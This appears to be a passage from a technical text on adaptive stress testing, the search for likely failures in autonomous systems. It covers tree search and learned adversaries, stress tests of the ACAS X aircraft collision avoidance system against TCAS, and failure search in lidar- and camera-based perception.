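The adversary must decide which seeds to try again and when to try new ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search for this, a planning algorithm best known for its use in game-playing programs. The root of the tree is the start of the run, each branch is a seed, and each node is the situation identified by the sequence of seeds leading to it. The algorithm simulates one complete run at a time and updates the tree after each one.

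A run begins with selection. At a node s̄, the algorithm chooses the seed x̄ with the highest value of

Q(s̄, x̄) + c · √( log N(s̄) / N(s̄, x̄) )

Here Q is the average total reward from this point onwards in earlier runs that used the seed, N(s̄) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s̄, x̄) is the number of those visits in which the algorithm tried the seed. The second term is larger for seeds with few trials, and the constant c sets its weight. Suppose a node has had 100 visits, 95 with a seed that averages −3 and 5 with a seed that averages −6. With c = 3, the values are about −2.3 and −3.1, so the algorithm chooses the first seed. With c = 5, they are about −1.9 and −1.2, so it chooses the second.

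There are too many seeds to try them all. If the algorithm took a new seed at every visit, it would never try one twice, and each seed's average would come from a single trial. A rule called progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new seed only while the node has fewer than k · N(s̄)^α seeds. With k and α both set to 0.5, a node can have 5 seeds after 100 visits and 50 after 10,000.

Selection continues down the tree until the run reaches a situation that has no node yet. The algorithm adds one node for it (expansion) and finishes the run with random seeds (rollout). It then goes back along the path through the tree and updates each seed's average with the total reward that followed that seed (backup).

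For the cart, seeds that make the first look miss soon have higher average totals. After a first miss, a random continuation ends in failure with probability 0.19, because failure requires at least one of the other two looks to miss. After a first detection, both remaining looks have to miss, and the probability is 0.01. With the bonus of 20, the average total is about 0.7 after a first miss and −1.0 after a first detection, so the search spends more of its runs on seeds that start with a miss, where failure is more likely.

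The algorithm has to record the best run separately because the tree doesn't store whole runs. Each run adds only one node to the tree, and the rest of the run, the rollout, affects only the averages. The best failure may well occur in a rollout, and the tester could not then reproduce it from the tree. The algorithm therefore compares each run's total with the highest so far and, if the new total is higher, saves that run's complete list of seeds. The tester can replay this list to study the failure.

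With progressive widening, the tree search converges to the best path as the number of runs grows without limit, but the tester cannot tell from this guarantee how close the search has come after a day of computing.

### Adversaries that learn a rule

A neural network can replace the tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif et al., 2019) compares the two on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The adversary controlled the acceleration of one or two pedestrians and the noise in the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. A tracker smoothed these measurements before the car used them. The tree search chose seeds without receiving the state, while the network received each pedestrian's position and speed relative to the car.

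In all three scenarios, the network found collisions that were more probable than those the tree search found. In the scenario with two pedestrians, the network's path scored −52 and the tree search's scored −161, where 0 would be a collision without any unusual disturbance. Part of the gap came from the tree search's use of seeds. It could not reduce the sensor noise to exactly zero, and small amounts added up over the run. Because one seed governed both pedestrians, it also could not leave the first undisturbed while steering the second into the car.

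Koren and colleagues also say that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search, but their figures don't support this in every case. In the second scenario, the network took 800,000 steps and the tree search 1.85 million. The tree search's figure is the average of 100 runs multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. An average run took about 18,500 steps to reach its first collision, far fewer than the network used.

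The network's input included the pedestrians' movements but not the tracker's memory. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed the need for the state by using a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its inputs are the starting situation and the disturbance it output at the previous step. Because the adversary controls everything random, the starting situation and the past disturbances determine the present state, just as a list of seeds does. A single recurrent network can also cover a range of starts, whereas a tree is valid for only one. In their example, the car began between 26 and 44 metres from the crosswalk at speeds from about 8 to 14 metres per second.

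These driving studies replaced the log-probability with the Mahalanobis distance, a simpler measure of how unusual a disturbance is, which counts standard deviations from the average. This can change which failure the search ranks highest. Suppose one path has ten disturbances of one standard deviation each and another has a single disturbance of five. The distances add up to 10 and 5, so training favors the second path. But under a normal distribution, each disturbance lowers the log-probability by half the square of its distance, for a total of 5 on the first path and 12.5 on the second. The first path is therefore about 1,800 times as probable. An adversary trained on summed distances tends to concentrate its disturbances in a few large errors, and the path it returns may not be the most likely failure.

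### Unavoidable and repetitive failures

In two of the three crosswalk scenarios, the adversary walked a pedestrian into the car. Koren and colleagues concede that a designer can't learn what to improve from such collisions, and they proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible. The third scenario exposed a real defect, since the car ignored people until they had stepped into the road.

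*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) does this with a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules calculate a minimum safe distance from the two parties' speeds, response times and braking ability. If they get closer than that, each must respond in a prescribed way, usually by braking at or above a minimum rate. The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a set fraction of the run. If the run ends without such a failure, the fraction of the run in which the car broke the rules replaces the miss distance in the reward.

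With the original reward, most collisions in the experiment were not the car's fault. With the new one, the car broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. This is partly because the new reward no longer counted other collisions. The paper gives a more informative example, in which sensor noise keeps the car from braking at all when a pedestrian walks out in front of it. The rules apply to the actual movements of the car and the pedestrian, so a car that responds correctly to a wrong measurement is still at fault. This is appropriate for a test of the whole system, including its sensors. Because the rules cover the car's conduct, pedestrians in the test can also cross illegally, as happened in Tempe.

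The same paper deals with repetition by adding a bonus for failures in which the vehicles and pedestrians take different paths from those in earlier failures. In a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, the original search returned 25 failures, all of which involved a pedestrian coming too close to a car that had already stopped. With the bonus and the same number of iterations, the search returned 15 failures of this kind, 4 in which the first car braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car followed the first too closely.

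The bonus moves the search away from its original aim, because a less probable failure can now outscore a more probable one by being different. It also compares only movements on the road. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in one run because its tracker lost her and in another because it misjudged her speed. If everyone moves the same way in both runs, the bonus treats them as the same failure, though they need different fixes.

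### Searching without a distance

A human has to choose the miss distance, and for some failures there is no obvious choice. A car two metres from a pedestrian may be safe because its tracker is following her reliably. Without the miss distance, the adversary's only guidance from safe runs is their log-probabilities, which lead it away from failure. For the cart, the most probable safe run has three detections, which is as far from failure as a run can be.

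*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) adapts Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must complete many steps before scoring. Go-Explore keeps a collection of situations it has reached, picks a promising one, replays the disturbances that led there and explores at random from that point. The original version identified situations by the state of the game. The adapted version groups them by the step number and the latest disturbance, rounded to a coarse grid, so it works when the state is hidden.

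Koren and Kochenderfer compared a recurrent network, the tree search and Go-Explore on three versions of the crosswalk scenario. In the easy version, the adversary received the distance between the car and the pedestrian, and all three methods found collisions. The medium version withheld the distance, and a collision required unlikely disturbances. The recurrent network found no collision in 100 iterations, while the other two methods did, and the tree search's collisions were more probable than Go-Explore's. The hard version divided the same time into 100 steps instead of 50, and only Go-Explore found a collision.

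Each method did best under different conditions, so a tester who knows little about the failures in advance has reason to try more than one. Koren and Kochenderfer also took the best failure from each method and trained a network to improve it, starting from the last step of the run and moving the starting point back one step at a time. This made every failure they had found more probable. The improvement stage used batches ten times as large as those in the first search, so some of the gain may be due to the extra computing.

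The coarse grouping can discard a history that matters when the policy has a memory. After the cart's second look, the histories "detection, miss" and "miss, miss" fall into one group because they share the same step number and latest disturbance. The algorithm keeps only one of them, preferring the one with the better score. This is harmless for the cart, because "detection, miss" is more probable and leads to the most likely failure when the third look is also a miss. In another system, the discarded history could be the only one that leads to a failure.

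### One failure out of many

Even a perfect search for the most likely failure returns only one path. For the cart, that path accounts for only about a third of the total failure probability when a person is present. To find other failures, a designer can repeat the search with a bonus for new ones, or use methods that sample from all failures in proportion to their probability.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) argues that the most likely failure is useful partly because its probability is an upper limit on that of any other failure path. The paper also acknowledges that the search may converge on a local optimum, a path that is better than all similar paths but not the best overall. The probability of that path is not an upper limit. For example, a search that stopped at three misses would report a failure with a probability of 0.001 and overlook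 three others that are each nine times as likely. From a failure path, a tester can safely conclude only that the most likely failure is at least as probable as this one.

### Use in recent work

Work from 2026 keeps the adversary's decision problem but often replaces the seeds and the tree with a trained network. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test a ship's collision avoidance system in a simulation assembled from separate models. Different companies can supply these models as sealed files that expose only their inputs and outputs. The adversary steers several other ships by choosing points for them to head towards, and the reward discourages abrupt changes of course so that the ships behave realistically.

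The adversary observes some of the simulation's outputs but not its full state, so Sitorus and colleagues treat its task as a POMDP. They train a recurrent network that retains information from earlier observations and actions. Like the policies it is meant to test, this network can lose information that matters later. Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained adversary worked across different encounters and could be made effective against another version of the collision avoidance system. A saved list of seeds can't be reused this way, because a changed policy responds differently and the same seeds then lead to different situations.

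The complaint about implausible failures has shaped newer methods for driving. *Dynasto* (2026) combines a learned adversary with a search over starting conditions in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. It discards failures in which the adversary's vehicle came unrealistically close or moved in a physically implausible way, then groups the hundreds that remain into a smaller number of types by pattern of interaction. With the same number of test runs, it found about 60 to 70% more valid failures than a learned adversary alone. The number of valid failures depends on the plausibility rules, so stricter rules could give a different percentage.

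*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) also builds driving scenarios with a tree search. It lists earlier uses of adaptive stress testing on autonomous electric ferries, language models that make plans, and controllers ranging from simple feedback rules to deep reinforcement learning. For the language models, the disturbances are changes to the prompt.

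*Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) applies the approach to physical hardware, using Monte Carlo tree search to decide how much stress to put on a device at each stage of a reliability test. The damage is permanent, so the tester can't return the device to an earlier state and try another branch. The aim is also the opposite of a search for failures, since the tester wants to learn how the device wears out without destroying it.

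## What did the search find in an aircraft collision avoidance system?

Large passenger aircraft have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s. It tracks nearby aircraft and, some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. Engineers call these instructions resolution advisories. Its hand-written rules project the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS issued more and more unnecessary advisories as air traffic grew, and that its designers struggled to correct this because changing one rule could have effects that were hard to predict.

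Around 2010, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support a successor to TCAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. Ritchie Lee and his colleagues, who were on the team validating it, ran the first adaptive stress tests on prototypes from the FAA. They tested ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on large aircraft. It has the same inputs as TCAS and issues the same kinds of vertical advisories, but it chooses between them differently.

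### A policy computed in advance

ACAS X makes its decisions using a table that lists the expected cost of every possible advisory in each situation. The table describes a situation by five variables: the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The designers assigned a large cost to a collision. They assigned smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory so that the system would not alert pilots to every passing aircraft.

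Dynamic programming fills in the table backwards in time. It starts at the moment when the aircraft meet, when the cost depends only on whether they collide. It then goes back one step and calculates the expected cost of each advisory in each situation, using the probabilities and costs of the situations that could follow. The lowest expected cost becomes the cost of being in that situation, and the calculation repeats for the step before. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 and an advisory costs 100. If the probability of a collision is 0.03 without an advisory and 0.01 with an instruction to climb, the expected cost is 300 without an advisory and 100 + 100 = 200 with the instruction. The table stores both numbers, and the next step back uses the 200.

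This calculation assumes the state is known. In flight, the system has only a belief, which its tracker supplies as a set of possible states with weights. ACAS X therefore uses the QMDP approximation, which averages the stored costs over the belief. For example, climbing might have a cost of 200 if the other aircraft is descending and 1,000 if it is climbing, while descending has a cost of 900 in the first case and 150 in the second. If the probability that the other aircraft is descending is 0.6, the average costs are 520 for climbing and 600 for descending, so the system tells the pilot to climb. A small change in this estimate can reverse the advisory. If the probability is 0.5, the averages are 600 and 525, and the system tells the pilot to descend.

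The QMDP weakness that affected the car approaching the parked van probably matters less for ACAS X, because its surveillance equipment keeps measuring the other aircraft whatever the advisory. But waiting is sometimes the best choice in the table. In an example from Katz and colleagues, two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, and the best choice is to issue no advisory until it is clearer which will end up higher. Waiting avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves the pilots less time to respond.

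### What ACAS X cannot see

The other pilot's intentions are hidden from the system. When the designers computed the table, they modeled the other aircraft's future movements as random accelerations that average zero, so the policy cannot account for the fact that a pilot is about to level off or turn.

ACAS X also cannot measure the other aircraft's vertical rate, so it has to estimate it from successive altitude reports, which come in steps of 25 feet. An aircraft climbing at 300 feet per minute rises 5 feet per second, so its reported altitude stays the same for five seconds and then jumps by 25 feet. From two reports a second apart, its vertical rate would appear to be either zero or 1,500 feet per minute. The tracker smooths out these jumps, so its estimate lags behind real changes in vertical rate. Turns are also hard to follow because the system has to infer them from measurements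 of distance and bearing.

### The experiment

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, published the first results, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* later repeated them with further experiments. The testers could not see the internal state of the prototype, version 0.8.5, so they used the search over random seeds. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision.

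For encounters between two aircraft, the testers drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar recordings of US airspace. The model gives realistic positions, speeds and headings for aircraft that are likely to come close. It also describes how pilots change their speed, climb and turn from second to second when they have no advisory, and these changes were the disturbances that the adversary chose. The search tried 2,000 runs of up to 50 seconds from each starting situation.

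Every aircraft carried ACAS X, and every pilot obeyed it. Pilots responded to the first advisory after five seconds and to any later one after three, and they kept flying as before until they responded. After that, the advisory determined the aircraft's vertical movement, but the adversary could still change the aircraft's speed and heading. The sensors had no noise.

The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. The testers also ran random simulations with the same computing time, up to about 2,500 seconds per encounter, and found none. They then tested encounters between three aircraft, placed at equal angles on a circle and all heading for the centre, with 1,000 runs per search. The search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 of these encounters. The testers did not compare this result with random simulation.

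### Failures between two aircraft

Several failures depended on what the pilots did during the response delay. In one, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to one pilot, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the second response delay left too little time to avoid a near mid-air collision, which occurred 36 seconds into the run. The advisory relied on the predicted movements of both aircraft over the next five seconds, and the adversary had chosen movements that made the prediction wrong.

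In another run, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate, which shortened the time to closest approach while ACAS X was still estimating its path. In other runs, a pilot flew hard in the wrong direction before starting to comply. ACAS X resolved most such cases and usually failed only when the manoeuvre was very aggressive.

In other failures, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass. The simulation overstates how likely this is because its pilots did not react to traffic alerts, which are earlier warnings that another aircraft is nearby. Real pilots receive these alerts, which makes such a manoeuvre less likely. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier, but this would have caused more alerts in harmless encounters.

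Few of the failures had a single cause. In the run with the badly timed climb, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and one had changed its vertical rate twice before the first advisory.

### Three aircraft that all stay level

The clearest design flaw appeared with three aircraft. When two aircraft both carry a collision avoidance system, they exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. The one that chooses first sends the other either "do not climb" or "do not descend". With three aircraft, each pair coordinates separately.

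Each of the three pairs of aircraft has two possible arrangements, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations. In six of them, one aircraft is to pass above both others, one is to pass below both, and the third receives conflicting messages. The third stays level while the others move away from it, which is safe. In the other two, the arrangements form a circle, such as A passing above B, B above C, and C above A. Every aircraft then receives one message not to climb and one not to descend, so all three stay level and keep converging.

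The search found several encounters of this kind. In one, the near mid-air collision occurred after 38 seconds, although all three systems had followed the coordination rules and all three pilots had obeyed. Testing one aircraft at a time could not have revealed this, because the fault lies in how the arrangements between the pairs interact. Lee and colleagues showed the result to the developers and learned that it was a known problem with coordinating in pairs, and that the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

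Other failures with three aircraft had no obvious remedy. In one run, an aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft below it and a third closing in from above. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing*, it is doubtful that any satisfactory solution exists.

### Counts and rates

For 18 of the 100 starting situations, the search found at least one sequence of pilot actions that led to a failure. This does not mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters. The number rose when the testers allowed more computing time. For the other 82 encounters, either no failure was possible or the search missed one.

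The published probabilities of the failure paths are probability densities, so their values depend on the units of measurement. The run with the badly timed climb, for example, has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the model expressed vertical rates in feet per second instead of feet per minute, the density of each vertical rate would be 60 times as large, and the density of a path would increase by that factor for every vertical rate it contains. These values can rank paths from the same model, but they do not give the chance that an encounter will happen.

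Because the sensors had no noise, the search also tested only part of what makes the problem partially observable. The other pilot's intentions were hidden, and ACAS X had to estimate movements it could not measure directly, but the adversary could not delay, distort or remove a reading. Real errors in bearing are correlated over time, as Katz and colleagues note, so several wrong readings may come in a row. The experiment did not test whether such a run would make ACAS X fail.

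The simulated pilots could fly against an advisory only during a fixed response delay, after which they always obeyed it. The search therefore could not find failures caused by different delays or continued disobedience. In 2002, for example, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

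### Testing one system against another

The FAA also had to decide whether ACAS X should replace TCAS, which already worked well. For that decision, the most informative failures are the ones TCAS would have prevented. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues search for these directly in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They run two simulators side by side with the same random seeds. The simulators are identical except that one contains the system under test and the other a baseline.

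The adversary's reward at the end depends on both outcomes. With R_E for the failure bonus, and d₁ and d₂ for the miss distances of the system under test and the baseline, there are four cases:

| System under test | Baseline | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| fails | safe | R_E + d₂ |
| safe | safe | d₂ − d₁ |
| fails | fails | 0 |
| safe | fails | −R_E − d₁ |

The reward also includes the log-probabilities of both runs.

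For the cart at the crossing, the baseline could be a policy that brakes after a single detection. When a person is present, the runs in which only the original policy fails are those with exactly one detection, which have a total probability of 0.027. The baseline never fails when the original policy succeeds, so it is at least as safe in every case. This is not true of either ACAS X or TCAS, since each can fail where the other succeeds.

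Lee and colleagues tested a later prototype of ACAS X, version 0.10.3, on 2,700 encounters between two aircraft. Each search ran for 3,000 iterations and took three hours on one processor, for a total of 8,100 processor-hours. The developers already knew about failures in which a pilot accelerates heavily against an advisory, so the reward function penalised them. Among the ten best paths from each encounter, 27,000 in all, there were 28 in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. *Adaptive Stress Testing* also reports the reverse experiment, which found 39 paths in which only TCAS failed.

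The 28 paths come from only 10 starting situations, and the 39 come from 22. Paths from the same start may be variations of one failure, so the number of starts is probably the better measure. The search found TCAS failing alone from more than twice as many starts as ACAS X, but on only 39% more paths. Both counts favour ACAS X, though neither measures how much safer it is.

Some of the difference may also come from the simulated pilots. The same seeds produce the same pilot actions only until the two systems issue different advisories. After that, the aircraft are in different situations, and the same seed can lead to different actions. TCAS may therefore have avoided a collision in some runs partly because its pilots happened to fly differently.

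### What separated the two systems

ACAS X tended to fail where TCAS did not when it alerted too late for fast-moving aircraft. In one run, each aircraft was moving vertically towards the other at more than 70 feet per second, so they closed more than 700 feet of vertical distance during a five-second response delay. ACAS X issued advisories for both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could do so. It then strengthened the advisories in the original directions, which brought the aircraft back towards each other. With TCAS in the same encounter, there was no advisory and the aircraft passed safely.

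In other runs, TCAS prevented the near mid-air collision by alerting earlier. ACAS X's later alerts help it avoid unnecessary ones, so the search had found a drawback of a deliberate design choice. One of these runs began with the aircraft pointing away from each other but turning towards each other, and it is unclear how real aircraft would have reached those positions. The search never changes the starting conditions, so its results don't show whether those conditions are realistic.

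The TCAS failures often involved reversed advisories. In one run, the aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and one of them changed its vertical rate just before the first advisories. TCAS issued these as the aircraft were crossing in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and a third crossing ended in a near mid-air collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* suggests that TCAS's simpler tracker may have contributed, because it estimates a changing vertical rate with more error and delay than the tracker in ACAS X. If so, the difference between the two systems' results came partly from how well each estimated the hidden state.

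### The simulated risk

To estimate how often the systems fail, Lincoln Laboratory ran large numbers of random encounters without an adversary. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reproduces the results for ACAS Xa version 0.10.3 and the current version of TCAS:

| Set of encounters | Number of encounters | TCAS, near mid-air collisions per 10,000 | ACAS Xa, near mid-air collisions per 10,000 | Reduction |
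|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-based model | 6.0 million | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

In a separate set of encounters, ACAS X also issued 52% fewer alerts and 46% fewer reversals. These figures are better evidence for replacing TCAS than the search results, because they weight each encounter by how often the model produces it. They still depend heavily on the choice of encounters, as the difference between 17% and 54% shows. The 2015 paper reports that an earlier prototype had about 65% less risk than TCAS when both aircraft carried the same system.

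A rough calculation suggests that the stress tests and the risk estimates describe different conditions. At the speed of the differential study, 2,500 seconds would allow about 1,400 random runs per encounter, or 140,000 runs over 100 encounters. At 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, those runs would be expected to produce about 24, but the random simulations found none. One possible reason is that risk assessments normally include sensor noise and altimeter errors, which the stress tests left out. The risk may also be concentrated in a few starting situations that a sample of 100 encounters can easily miss.

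### From prototype to service

Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, who used them to assess the remaining risk and guide further work. The developers already knew about two of the main patterns, the three-way conflict and pilots flying against advisories, which shows that the search can find real weaknesses without being directed to them. Most of the other findings were rare encounters in which earlier alerts would have helped, and the designers had to weigh that benefit against unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic.

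The search was one of several tools. The FAA also used mathematical proofs about parts of the system, and Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month cycle of simulation and adjustment. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and later evaluated ACAS Xa for nine months in ordinary operations. That evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracker, and simulations without sensor noise are poorly suited to finding tracker faults.

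The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the FAA's technical standard for the equipment took effect in February 2020. In March 2022, the FAA stopped accepting new applications under the old TCAS standard. But according to undated FAA slides that were online in May 2025, the agency had granted no certifications for ACAS Xa. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the system that regulations require.

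ACAS X came up again in Congress after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The February text of the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026) would have the FAA study whether ACAS Xa could keep issuing alerts at lower altitudes than the current standard allows. Another bill would require a plan for deploying ACAS X, including the steps needed for aircraft operators to adopt it widely.

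## How are failures found in policies that rely on learned perception?

In the ACAS X tests, each sensor reading was a single number, such as a distance or an altitude, and the adversary did not change it. Many newer policies instead receive camera images or lidar scans, and a neural network has to identify and locate objects from this data. This gives an adversary far more numbers to disturb. A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 numbers, so a ten-second run at ten frames a second contains about 92 million.

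Most changes to pixel values correspond to nothing in the world. An adversary that can set every pixel freely can usually find a faint pattern that makes a detector miss a pedestrian, but a camera would almost never produce that pattern by chance. Nobody can say how unlikely the pattern is, so the search can't rank it by likelihood against other failures. Testers therefore usually change the scene in front of the sensor, the output of the perception network, or the input of a model that generates images.

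### Changing the scene

A tester can vary physical causes, such as rain, glare or the position of an object, and have a simulator compute what the sensor would record. A single number, the rain rate, then determines how thousands of lidar points change, and the tester can estimate from weather records how often it rains that hard. The errors also follow a realistic pattern over time. A parked van that hides a person hides her in every frame, so the simulation automatically produces the repeated misses that doubled the cart's failure rate.

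This approach takes a lot of computation, because the perception network has to process new sensor data at every step of every run. The results also depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the sensor. The search only covers causes the tester thought to include, so a search over rain rates can't find a failure that occurs only when the sun is low.

### Replacing perception with an error model

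The tester can also skip the image and sample the perception system's error directly from an error model. To build the model, engineers run the detector on labelled images, record what it missed or misplaced, and fit a probability distribution to the errors. In the simulation, the policy receives the true state with a random error added. The cart example has used an error model from the start, since "detects a person with probability 0.9" replaces a camera and a network.

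*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) models the errors of a camera-based detector that looks for other aircraft. A very small network, trained on the detector's results for 10,000 simulated images, uses the altitude difference and the time until the aircraft meet to predict how likely the detector is to see the other aircraft. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) fits error models to a public set of driving recordings and uses them to compare cameras, lidar and a combination of both in a driving simulator. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) uses an error model to test an automated braking system with a camera. It simulates dangerous errors more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards, so it needs fewer runs to estimate a small failure probability.

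Error models are fast, but they contain only the kinds of error that occurred in the data. Models fitted frame by frame also don't capture how one missed detection depends on the last. A failure path from such a test might consist of missed detections in frames 12 to 20, without showing what kind of image would cause them.

### Searching the inputs of a generative model

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images resembling those it was trained on. Its input is a latent vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred random numbers. A small change to the vector usually produces another plausible image, such as the same road in different light. The adversary can search over latent vectors instead of pixels. The vectors come from a known distribution, which can serve as a disturbance model, although a vector's probability density may not match how often such a scene occurs in deployment.

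*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina et al., 2022) points out that attacks using one common type of generative model need ample data to look realistic and don't account for sequences of observations. The need for data is a particular problem because testers are often looking for rare conditions, and a model trained on few images of snow, for example, will seldom produce good ones. Researchers have also used generative models to define the set of plausible images for approximate proofs about camera-based controllers.

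### A stress test with simulated rain

Delecki and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to perception by changing the scene. They tested a system that combined a network that detected vehicles in lidar scans, a tracker, and a network that predicted where each vehicle would go. All three were common reference systems at the time. They took 123 clear-weather recordings of 20 seconds each and used a physics-based program to add rain to the scans by removing some lidar points, shifting others and adding reflections from raindrops. A Monte Carlo tree search chose the disturbance at each step, with rain rates of 20 to 40 millimetres per hour in one experiment and 5 to 15 in the others.

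A tracking failure occurred if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure occurred if all five of its most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's actual position. Errors that also occurred without rain didn't count. The table gives the percentage of recordings in which each search found a failure:

| Search | Heavy rain | Mild rain | Mild rain, prediction failures only |
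|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.1 | 22.1 | 21.9 |
| Tree search | 51.2 | 31.7 | 29.3 |

In heavy rain, the tree search found failures in twice as many recordings as the other search with the same number of iterations. Its advantage was smaller in mild rain. When both tracking and prediction failures counted, all the failures were in tracking, because the tracker lost vehicles before their predicted paths could go wrong.

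Delecki and colleagues also tried an attack that removes the lidar points on which the detector relies most. It found failures in 69.1% of recordings, but the share of the affected vehicle's points it removed was about 200 times the share the tree search removed in heavy rain. In a separate example, where each point on one vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing, the tree search found that losing 15 points at a single moment could reverse the vehicle's estimated heading, so that the system expected it to drive in the opposite direction. The attack removed 112 points from the same vehicle.

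Because the test used recordings, the car never acted on the errors, so the results don't show how many of these failures would have led to a collision. In one failure, the rain made a vehicle in the next lane appear to turn into the car's path. On the road, the car might have braked hard for no reason, or waited for another scan and driven on.

Delecki and colleagues suggested testing systems that combine detection and prediction in a single network. Many newer policies go further and compute actions directly from images, so they may not produce a list of tracked objects that a tester could disturb or compare with the truth. In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly tested such policies by changing the scene and judging what the policy did.

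### When a perception error matters

The rain test counted a tracking error of 2 metres as a failure whether or not the other vehicle posed any danger. One could argue that a perception error matters only if it changes the action at a moment when the action matters. For example, when a person is present, the cart's sensor misses her 0.3 times per run on average. Of these 0.3 misses, 0.243 (81%) occur in runs with a single miss, where the cart brakes anyway, so they do no harm.

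How much a miss matters depends on the looks before it:

| Look | Earlier detections | Chance of failure after a detection | Chance of failure after a miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none yet possible | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third look fits the argument because a miss there matters only if it changes the decision to brake. The first look fits less well because the cart takes no action at that point, yet a miss raises the chance of failure by 0.18 by staying in the cart's memory. Similarly, in Tempe, each change of class erased positions that the software needed later. The argument is sound only if it includes an error's effect on later actions, through the policy's memory or through what its sensors can detect next.

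Corso and colleagues turned the argument into a method for designing perception systems. Their risk function ρ(s, ε) is the expected cost if perception makes the error ε in state s, the controller acts on it, and later errors follow the error model. If the error model is uncertain, the designer can average over only the worst outcomes instead of all of them. The importance of accurate perception in a state is then

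w(s) = max_ε ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

The quantity w is the risk after the worst possible error minus the risk after no error. For two aircraft about to collide, w is low because it is too late for a detection to help. It is highest when there is just enough time to avoid the collision if the system detects the other aircraft now. Corso and colleagues generated more training images for states with a high w and penalised risky errors during training.

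The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. For example, suppose a controller uses camera images to keep a pole upright. If the pole leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push it back, while an estimate of 0 makes it do nothing. An ordinary measure of accuracy scores the two errors equally.

They then tested aircraft detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took avoiding action. Detectors trained with both techniques had 37% fewer near mid-air collisions than the baseline. The choice of training images accounted for most of this, with a 33% reduction on its own. Yet the new detectors and the baseline were almost equally accurate on a separate set of images with aircraft positions spread evenly over the field of view. Precision, the share of reported aircraft that were actually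 there, was 0.78 for the baseline and 0.79 for the new detectors. Recall, the share of real aircraft that the detector found, was 0.38 and 0.39. These differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty, so an engineer choosing by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the safer detectors.

Average accuracy hid the difference because it gave every image the same weight. Recall calculated only on the images with a high w would probably have revealed it. But calculating w requires a model of the controller and the encounter as well as the detector.

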